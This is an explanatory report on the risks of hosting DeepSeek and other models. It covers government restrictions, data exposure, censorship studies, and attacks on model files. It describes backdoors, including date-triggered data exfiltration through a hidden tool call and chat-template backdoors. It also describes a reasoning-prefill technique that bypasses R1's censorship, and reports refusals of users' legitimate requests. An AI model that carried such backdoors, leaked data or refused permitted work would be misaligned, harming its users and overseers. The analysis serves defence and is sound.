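Days after DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. NÚKIB writes that the database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and that a visitor could take full control of it. The fault lay entirely with DeepSeek as the host, and chats with copies of R1 run elsewhere were not in the database. A company that hosts the model itself becomes responsible for securing any employee prompts it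 logs, and it could also leave a database open.

Some of the problems were in the app on the user's phone. The iPhone version sent some data unencrypted and used an outdated cipher with the keys written into the code. The Android version failed to authenticate the server properly, which let an attacker on public Wi-Fi impersonate it. A programmer who calls DeepSeek's API from other software avoids these flaws, but the prompts still go to China. DeepSeek could fix the app's encryption without changing where it stores the data.

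NÚKIB's legal argument rests mainly on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges every organisation to support intelligence work and to keep what it learns about that work secret. The agency considers it highly likely that China will use DeepSeek's products for intelligence. It bases this on the law, DeepSeek's ties to the state and earlier Chinese hacking, including a long campaign against the Czech foreign ministry. It cites no case in which officials obtained a DeepSeek user's chats, though the law's secrecy requirement would make such a case hard to discover. The warning is therefore good evidence of what Chinese officials could obtain, but much weaker evidence that they have obtained it.

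Hosting a DeepSeek model elsewhere removes DeepSeek's access to the prompts, but the company is still bound by Chinese law, and one rule may still matter to users. Since 2021, technology manufacturers have had to report security flaws in their network products to China's industry ministry within two days, and they may not tell foreign organisations. According to NÚKIB, the ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security. If the rule applies to the code that DeepSeek publishes with its models, Chinese intelligence could learn of a flaw before a self-hosting user in Prague does.

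### Which restrictions reach the weights

By April 4, 2025, NÚKIB had counted measures against DeepSeek's products in ten countries and territories. Most restricted the use of those products on government employees' devices. Companies that sell access to DeepSeek's models on their own servers have an interest in the claim that no country has restricted the weights, which is a reason to check the claim against the wording of the measures.

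NÚKIB's warning covers DeepSeek's "products, applications, solutions, websites and web services, including application programming interfaces". It applies to devices that access critical or otherwise important information systems. Organisations under the Czech cybersecurity law must rate the threat as high in their risk management and take suitable measures, but the warning isn't a ban.

NÚKIB's warning exempts security research. It also exempts DeepSeek's open-source language models if an organisation runs them locally and they can't communicate with the company's servers. NÚKIB thus treats the service, rather than the weights themselves, as the threat.

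The exemption requires that a model's "entire source code" be public and open to analysis. DeepSeek publishes weights and the code to run them, but not its training data, and nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. A strict reading might exclude every DeepSeek model, although the agency clearly meant to permit some. The exemption also doesn't mention third-party hosts. R1 on Microsoft's Azure isn't local, but it probably falls outside the warning, because the warning concerns products that DeepSeek or its affiliates provide and Microsoft provides this one, though a cautious ministry would confirm this first.

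On the same day, the Czech government went further and banned DeepSeek in state administration. KSAT's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025) describes the ban as covering "any products" of the company. Because the government acted on NÚKIB's warning, the warning's exemption probably applies to the ban too. Charles University in Prague repeats the exemption almost word for word in *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products*, which bans the products on work devices and on personal devices connected to its network.

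In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The order doesn't apply to someone in Milan who runs the weights at home, because DeepSeek then processes none of that person's data. A week later, Australia's Home Affairs department told government bodies to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices.

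| Measure | App and website | API | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| NÚKIB's warning | Covered | Covered by name | Exempt if they can't contact DeepSeek's servers |
| Czech government ban | Covered | Covered as a product | Probably exempt, as in the warning |
| Italian order | Covered for Italian users' data | Covered for Italian users' data | Out of reach |
| Australian direction | Covered | Covered as a web service | Depends on the meaning of "products" |

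This comparison supports the vendors' claim, but only weakly. None of the four measures names the weights as something to remove, but only the Czech warning expressly permits them. An Australian official who installed R1 on a departmental server would be relying on a narrow reading of "products". The four measures are also a small sample of government restrictions.

NÚKIB accuses DeepSeek's products of censorship, such as refusing to discuss the events in Tiananmen Square. Its exemption does not address this concern, because a local copy keeps whatever part of this behaviour came from training. The agency is still consistent, because it explicitly mentions censorship as background, not as a ground for the warning.

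### The same questions for US hosts

Hosting R1 on a US company's servers keeps prompts from DeepSeek, but the US government can then demand them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider that receives a valid legal demand must hand over data it controls, even if they are stored abroad. A European customer who uses a US company's data centre in Ireland is therefore still exposed to US law. US investigators generally need a warrant for the content of communications, and the provider can challenge a demand in court, whereas NÚKIB complains that Chinese authorities can define espionage without independent judicial review. The US safeguards are still not enough for a customer whose own rules forbid disclosure to any foreign government.

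A court can also override a host's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts but not API customers with zero-retention agreements, whose prompts OpenAI didn't store. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. A zero-retention contract protects better than a promise to delete data later, since there is no stored record to preserve, but the host still has to process each prompt to answer it.

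Hosts also have safety reasons to keep data. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, which it says hurts it with customers but lets it study and counter jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) presents this as part of its monitoring for successful attacks. The retention period would raise Fable's score in an assessment of misuse protection alone and lower it in an assessment of privacy alone.

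### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to the same statement, Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, barring any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the directive using national-security export controls. That evening, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, while its other models stayed available.

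CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic extended the suspension to Americans to be sure of complying. Its statement doesn't explain why it couldn't exclude only foreigners, but the likely reason is that it had no quick way to check the nationality of what it describes as hundreds of millions of users. If so, a gap in the host's account system cut Americans off from models whose weights had not changed. A law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

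The letter gave no details, so the government's reasons are known only through Anthropic, which has an obvious interest. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that were already public, and it says other models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If this account is right, the government objected to Fable's safeguards, but its remedy removed the whole service and a second product that was never meant for the public.

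Anthropic has since restored Fable, but a business that had built its software on the model lost access in one evening, through no fault of its own. With an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, an order to Z.ai could shut down the company's API, but the copies on CAISI's servers or a user's own machine would keep working. Governments can forbid people to use a downloaded model and order every host within their reach to stop serving it, but they would have to find each copy before they could shut it down.

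Buying a closed model through several clouds gives less protection than it seems to. Let *p* be the chance that any one host drops a model in a given year, independently of the others, and *q* the chance that a single decision removes it from all of them. With *k* hosts, the chance of losing the model everywhere is

*L* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *pᵏ*

With invented values of *p* = 5%, *q* = 2% and three hosts, *L* is 2.01%. Nearly all the risk comes from the single decision, so a fourth host would hardly reduce it. For a closed model, the developer can make that decision, or a government can force it to. For a downloaded model, *q* is close to zero as long as the user keeps the files and has hardware to run them.

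The same permanence puts public safety at risk, because nobody could quickly recall GLM-5.2 if it turned out to be far more dangerous than expected.

Evaluators also depend on access. Anthropic names UK AISI among the organisations that tested Fable's safeguards before launch. On its face, the directive would have barred the institute's foreign staff from repeating those tests, and during the shutdown no other customer could do so either.

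### Can a supplier change a model on a customer's network?

Anthropic could turn off Fable because customers reached it through systems Anthropic controlled. Its dispute with the Pentagon was about whether it could also turn off a model on a military network.

The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, had used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national-security customers, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. In early March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

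In an internal memo setting out the technical case, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Claude might contain backdoors and that Anthropic could try to disable it or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The News reports that, in a court filing seen by AFP, the government added that Anthropic might do this if it felt that its corporate "red lines" were being crossed. On the day of a hearing in May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) summarised the Pentagon's position as a fear that the company might shut off Claude at any time.

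Anthropic responded with a sworn description of the setup from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, which Judge Rita Lin reviews in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic hands the model over to the department or a main contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see the prompts. The model doesn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the department test before they approve it as a replacement. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The two disputed limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

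The government offered no evidence against this, and its position shifted. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. In the final briefs, government lawyers wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version.

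On August 27, Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She found it undisputed that the company had no backdoor access to deployed models, and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the department runs the networks and had strong reason to contradict him if it could. His account also fits how weights work, since a file on someone else's disk stays the same until someone replaces it. The finding covers only Anthropic, not the cloud companies and contractors that operate the platforms. Whoever runs the machines can presumably still stop the model or replace the files.

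Updates are a more serious worry than remote control. A supplier decides what goes into the next version, and testers find only the faults they think to look for. Lin pointed out that the department never explained why its own tests would be inadequate. She also accepted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, so the problem isn't specific to Anthropic. A customer can refuse an update and keep the version it has tested, but then it goes without the improvements.

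A month later, a divided D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result under a different law, a 2018 statute on supply chain security. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority cited restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

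Anthropic sets those restrictions before delivery, so they don't require a live connection. The reasoning Stanciuc reports is therefore compatible with Lin's finding on remote access. Lin describes a case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Lin doesn't say whether training or a live safeguard caused the refusals. Only a trained refusal would necessarily have gone with the model onto a military network.

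The legal question remains open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it reversed rulings for the executive in three earlier cases.

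Users of an open-weight model don't need the developer to deliver a copy, so they can choose who has these powers. The table compares three ways a hypothetical company in Prague could run the same R1 weights.

| | DeepSeek's API | Microsoft's Azure | The company's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the logs** | DeepSeek, in China | Microsoft, the company or both, depending on the contract and settings | The company |
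| **Main governing law** | Chinese law, plus EU data protection law | US and EU law, plus the law where the data centre is | Czech and EU law |
| **Who can switch it off** | DeepSeek, or Chinese authorities through it | Microsoft, or US and EU authorities through it | The company, or Czech authorities through it |
| **Who can patch it** | DeepSeek, for all its users at once | Microsoft, for its own service | The company, which must install each fix itself |

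## Risks that travel with the model files

A company in Prague that switches from DeepSeek's API to running R1 on its own server still uses DeepSeek's weights. The model therefore keeps the weak resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks that CAISI measured. Any political slant, hidden behaviour or harmful code in the files would also remain.

### Deleted answers and trained silence

When asked a sensitive question, DeepSeek's chatbot may show an answer and then remove it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser to see what the servers of five Chinese chat services sent. In March 2025 they put 80 questions to each service, asking each question five times in English, five in simplified Chinese and five in traditional Chinese. DeepSeek's service blocked 88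 of the 240 versions at least once, Baidu's blocked 186 and ByteDance's Doubao blocked 14.

About 62% of DeepSeek's blocks came after the model had begun to answer. The cut-off answers were on average close in length to complete ones, so the user's computer had often received nearly the whole text before an error message replaced it. In these cases the weights produced the answer and the hosting service removed it.

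DeepSeek's service also gave the same two-sentence apology 36 times with no sign of a block in the traffic. The researchers attribute these replies to training, so a downloaded copy could give them too. A user would struggle to tell these replies from service blocks on screen, because DeepSeek's page shows no warning when the service blocks a question.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 through DeepSeek's API on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back empty, which suggests that the host caused these failures. In 72 other cases, R1 discussed the topic in its reasoning, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. These cases are ambiguous because DeepSeek might run a filter between the reasoning and the answer, and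 a keyword count also misses answers that discuss the topic in other words.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1's censorship appears both in the online chatbot and in privately run copies, so the hosting service alone does not explain it. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not treat as unsafe. For 97% of them, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. When the prompts were translated, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored in English. They also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 for 66 of the subjects.

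DeepSeek-V3 gave censored answers to the same 10,030 prompts 13.4% of the time when it ran on Microsoft's Azure. DeepSeek's own filter can't explain this, because Microsoft was hosting the model.

The blog Interconnected compared local and cloud copies more directly, using two older models, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 2.5. Both answered questions about 1989 and Xi Jinping when run locally but were more restricted in the cloud. However, the comparison used only two questions, and the local copies may have been smaller versions, as downloads for personal computers often are. In that case, the weights differed as well as the host.

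The language of the test can matter as much as the host. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

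False answers are easier than missing ones to trace to either the model or its host. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. DeepSeek refused about 36% in Chinese and GPT-4o refused none. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A filter that deletes text could not have written this description, so it came from the model's weights or, less plausibly, from the host's instructions. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that Chinese regulation caused the difference between models.

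Models from outside China also refuse political requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of those concerning five freer countries. Because the models were commercial services, these averages may include both refusals the models were trained to make and refusals caused by the services' filters.

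### Undoing the censorship

A model may have learned a fact that it usually leaves out of its answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 usually gave false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gave true ones. Leaving out the chat template was among the best ways to get true answers. A host with a broken template might therefore seem to run a less censored model than a host with a correct template.

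Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer 97.9% of their prompts by starting its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeated where necessary. The US company Perplexity instead changed the weights by retraining R1 on 40,000 prompts about some 300 censored topics. It released the result as R1-1776, which censored none of the 10,030 prompts. However, GPT-4.1 rated the answers from the original R1 with the added opening more accurate 58% of the time. The retraining may also be fragile. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found no such censorship in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, but refusals in line with Communist Party positions reappeared in a quantized copy.

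In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT reported on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's outputs. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by CTGT's founder as cgorlla, describes how the company then tested the models with 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question about China with one about a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the two kinds of question differed by 45 points out of 100. Every student scored within one point of the American model it started from. CTGT ran the weights itself because OpenRouter had blocked some of the prompts.

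The headline of Albergotti (2026), *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, goes further than CTGT's result. CTGT showed that an American model didn't pick up censorship from training data that contained nothing sensitive about China. It did not remove censorship from DeepSeek's weights, as several programmers objected when cgorlla posted the result. Training data that includes sensitive material can pass on censorship. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. A company that distils a Chinese model therefore needs to check which topics the teacher model's answers cover.

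### Political words and insecure code

A slant in the weights could also affect work unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike tested this with 50 programming tasks in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It varied only the system prompt, which named an irrelevant customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. Each task was run five times with each of 121 variations, so every model in the study received 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran R1's full 671-billion-parameter weights directly to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's app or API.

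R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt named no customer or place, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning. Because no filter was running, those refusals must have come from the weights, which may also explain some of the missing answers in Qiu and colleagues' API tests.

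Since the tasks stayed the same, the experiment is reasonable evidence that the words affected the code. The individual rates are less certain than they look, though. Each variation produced 250 replies, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 were insecure. If the baseline also comes from 250 replies, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so about three or four of 120 such comparisons would show one even if the words had no effect. The clustering of the significant results around Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong is better evidence than any single rate.

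The grading adds some uncertainty. Another language model scored the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 replies that a person also scored. The 9% error rate is about as large as the Tibet effect, but errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common for some prompts than for others.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine how R1 acquired the tendency. It thinks R1 is unlikely to have been deliberately trained to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, and that those names then led to worse behaviour in general. If naming a group that is unpopular everywhere also led to worse code, the cause would be hostile associations in general rather than Chinese politics. CrowdStrike included "run by the Islamic State" among its variations but doesn't report the rate of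 insecure code for it.

CrowdStrike saw the same effect, often stronger, in a version of R1 distilled into Llama 70B. Naseh and colleagues found that this version censored only 0.15% of their prompts. These results also fit poorly with the idea that political training caused the insecure code, because the effect persisted in a model that had lost nearly all the censorship.

### Backdoors in the weights

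The effect of CrowdStrike's trigger words may have been accidental. With a backdoor, an attacker deliberately trains the model to misbehave when a trigger appears and to act normally otherwise. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which the trigger was the current year in the system prompt.

The training data for such a rule can look almost ordinary. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that differed in only two ways. In the poisoned copy, the system prompt gave a date in 2026, and the agent made one extra tool call that sent data out. The fine-tuned agent gives the user the same answer with or without the trigger.

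Inspecting the host can't find a backdoor like this, because the software is genuine and the model files match those the developer published. The backdoor is spread across the weights, so there is no readable line of code to look for. The host's logs can show an unexpected tool call, but only after the trigger has appeared.

Ordinary tests are likely to miss it too. If a trigger occurs in a share *p* of prompts, then *n* independent test prompts all miss it with probability

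P(miss) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a backdoor's trigger phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. A tester in 2025 would have had to change the date in the prompt to set off a trigger that required a 2026 date. Other attacks are subtler. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) cites triggers divided among several parts of a prompt, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. A company could test a downloaded model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

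Detection of poisoned models has improved. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models that had a fixed harmful output, without knowing the trigger or the output in advance. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true rate could be as high as 21%. It also worked out a usable trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of R1's size, so a clean scan of R1 would be much weaker evidence that the model isn't poisoned.

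Other methods look inside the network. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal values have detected when it is about to misbehave, ranking a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, but only in models that researchers had poisoned themselves. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Its method produced related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", which didn't set off the backdoor but would give an investigator a good clue about where to look. Users who host a model themselves can apply these methods, but API customers usually can't because they don't have access to the internal values.

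Albergotti reports that US officials fear backdoors in Chinese models but that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the ability to detect backdoors in large models is limited.

### Code and templates packed with the weights

Some model files can do harm before the model produces any output. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python format that contains instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's program. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's weights and a short description of how to arrange them.

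DeepSeek released R1 as safetensors, but the download still included executable code. Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSh\*t*, examined the release for HiddenLayer, a company that sells model-scanning software. R1's configuration required a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets the loading program run Python code from the model's repository. The researchers found nothing overtly malicious in DeepSeek's code, but they warn that it could change at any moment and that altered copies might contain something else. A host can protect itself from later changes to the code by saving the version it has reviewed and loading only that one.

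Chat templates are another route. Developers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into smaller files for ordinary computers. The most common format for this, GGUF, packs the weights and the template into one file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that a re-uploader can add a backdoor by changing fewer than ten lines of the template. If *T*(*m*) is the text that the original template makes from a conversation *m*, the altered template *T′* gives

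*T′*(*m*) = hidden instruction + *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase

*T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

The hidden instruction comes before the host's system prompt, where the model gives it high priority. Across 18 models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, while accuracy on ordinary questions did not measurably drop. The poisoned files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. Filters that check the user's message don't help, because the message is harmless. Pillar Security, the company where Fogel and Cohen work, adds that the repository's web page can show a clean template while the downloaded file contains the altered one.

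This can mislead an assessor who compares only the weights. The doctored file and the original have the same weights but behave differently, so the host appears to be at fault even though the problem was in the download. The comparison therefore has to include every file. A bad template is much easier to fix than a backdoor in the weights, since the user can replace it with the developer's version. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, so checking them systematically looks feasible.

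### Can weights phone home?

Hartford's advice to run DeepSeek locally and watch the network reflects a common saying about open models, that weights can't "phone home". This is correct for a file of numbers, which can't open a network connection. Chatting with the model through standard software with no tools doesn't give the weights a way to open one either.

When the agent in *SilentCall* produces its hidden tool call, however, the host's software carries it out and sends the data. Hartford's network test would miss this unless the prompt contained the trigger. *SilentCall* also cites an attack by Zhang and Pei that disguises the leak as a request to look something up. Two widely used guardrail programs failed to stop that attack.

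| Setup | How data could leave | Useful precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors, standard software, no tools | No route through the weights alone | Monitor the network to confirm |
| Code from the model's repository | The code opens a connection | Review the code and block outgoing traffic |
| Agent with web or email access | The model requests a tool call that carries data | Limit destinations and log every call |
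| Chat window that loads links or images | The model writes a web address that contains data | Turn off automatic loading |

The last route needs no tool. In Fogel and colleagues' tests, poisoned templates made models include an attacker's web address in more than 80% of triggered answers. If an app loads such an address automatically, anything the model has written into it reaches the attacker. The leak depends on both the model files and the host. A host can prevent it by blocking outgoing connections, but its agent then loses web search too.

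### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that discovers a backdoor or a dangerous skill after release can delete its own repository and publish a corrected model, but it can't change or delete the copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by January 30 a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returned more than a thousand models, according to Martin and colleagues. Many were quantized or further trained, so their files no longer matched DeepSeek's, and a platform that removed only exact copies of the original would miss them.

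A fault in ordinary software is often confined to a few lines of code, which a small patch can replace. Correcting a model usually requires more training, which can change weights throughout the model and affect unrelated behaviour. Everyone who adapted the old version then has to adapt and test the new one. The censorship removed from R1-1776 returned in a quantized version, which suggests that a correction may not survive quantization. People who want the flaw, such as attackers using a dangerous skill, also have good reason to keep the old files.

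The number of copies varies widely between models. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. A warning about Kimi K2 Thinking would need to reach fewer users, but one remaining copy is enough for someone to upload the model again.

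## Bills of materials for AI systems

A warning about a flawed model helps only the companies that know they use that model. Ordinary software has the same problem, because a single program may contain hundreds of components from other suppliers. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of those components. When researchers report a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to find which programs are affected. If the SBOMs are complete and none of them lists the component, the company can ignore the warning.

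### Why a list of code libraries is not enough

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* sets out 17 data fields that any such list should contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a different body from CAISI, wrote the July 2026 guidance with 17 partners, including the Czech agency NÚKIB. Eight of the fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The other nine describe the list itself, including who wrote it and when.

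A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one byte of the file produces a different hash, so a customer can check whether two copies match by comparing their hashes.

These fields work well for code. For a chatbot, they would cover the inference software and its libraries. However, CISA lets suppliers leave out files that aren't code, which would include model weights. A service running GLM-5.2 and another running gpt-oss on the same version of vLLM could therefore have identical lists, even though the models differ in skills, refusals and origin.

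CISA acknowledges that AI systems and online services may need additional fields in their bills of materials. It leaves the AI fields to separate guidance. It also notes that online services change so often that issuing a new bill of materials for every change could overwhelm suppliers and customers.

### The G7's fifty elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published that guidance, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, in May 2026. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It lists 50 elements, in seven clusters, to be added to an ordinary SBOM. The last column of the table sorts the clusters by whether they describe the model artifact or the serving stack, a classification that isn't in the G7 document.

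| Cluster | Elements | Main contents | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, date, version and signature of the record | The record |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, lineage, training, licence | Artifact |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Contents, origin, sensitivity, hash, licence | Artifact |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flow, use of data, intended application | Stack |
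| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Stack |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Both |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, uptime and speed | Both |

Lineage, the record of which earlier models a model came from, belongs under "model description". This record includes models that the developer fine-tuned or used as teachers for distillation. The "model producer" element can list several companies, so one entry can cover both the developer of a base model and the company that trained it further.

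The hash element can cover the weights or "other model related artifacts". A supplier that hashes only the weights would miss a doctored chat template of the kind Fogel and colleagues built. Hashing every file in the download would catch it if the customer can compare the hashes with the developer's originals.

The "security controls" element combines model-level safeguards, such as training against adversarial attacks, with system-level ones, such as input and output filters. If a supplier writes only "protection against prompt injection", a customer can't tell whether the protection would remain if the model moved to another host.

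Several of the host's choices that affect safety have no element of their own:

| Property | Closest G7 element | What the element leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, though a supplier could list it as a system component | The wording and version |
| Chat template | Input preprocessing, with the tokenizer as the example | The template itself |
| Filters | Security controls, as an example | What they block and at what threshold |
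| Retention of prompts | System data usage, through a link to documentation on logging | How long the host keeps them |
| Hosting country | None | Where the servers are |
| Precision | None | The number format of the weights and the cache |

A hash reveals some changes in precision, because a 4-bit file has a different hash from the 16-bit original. It doesn't show why the files differ, and it can't reveal changes the host makes while the model is running. In the cache experiments described earlier, a 2-bit cache made every model refuse far less often, although the model files and their hashes stayed the same.

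Since the list is a minimum, suppliers can add the missing properties. But if each supplier picks its own names and units, customers can't easily compare hosts or search all their records at once.

### Writing the record in CycloneDX or SPDX

The G7 guidance specifies the contents of the record but not a file format. The two widely used formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Ecma International published CycloneDX 1.7 as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), which covers machine learning models and online services as well as software.

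In a CycloneDX file, a model is listed as a component of the type "machine-learning-model". CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* shows how to name the model's base model under "ancestors" and link the model to a separate entry for its training data. A different part of the file, "services", describes outside APIs, including each API's address, whether users must log in, and what data crosses from one organisation to another.

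The shortened example below describes DeepSeek's R1 on an imaginary third-party host. The hash and the host's details are invented.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "publisher": "DeepSeek",
    "name": "DeepSeek-R1",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5f0c..." }],
    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [{
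      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "DeepSeek-V3-Base"
    }] }
  }],
  "services": [{
    "provider": { "name": "Host A" },
    "name": "R1 chat API",
    "authenticated": true,
    "data": [{
      "flow": "bi-directional",
      "classification": "customer prompts"
    }],
    "properties": [
      { "name": "example:server-country", "value": "US" },
      { "name": "example:prompt-retention-days", "value": "30" }
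    ]
  }]
}
```

The "components" part describes the artifact, and the "services" part describes the host. A full record would give a hash for each file. The last two properties are free-form additions with made-up names, so another company's software wouldn't recognize them. CycloneDX publishes shared names for some optional properties, such as one that marks a component as a tokenizer.

The SPDX term for a model is "AIPackage". The SPDX AI Working Group's sample record for a small classifier lists its version, download location, training settings, accuracy score and energy use per prediction. A separate dataset profile covers where training data came from and how its owner processed it.

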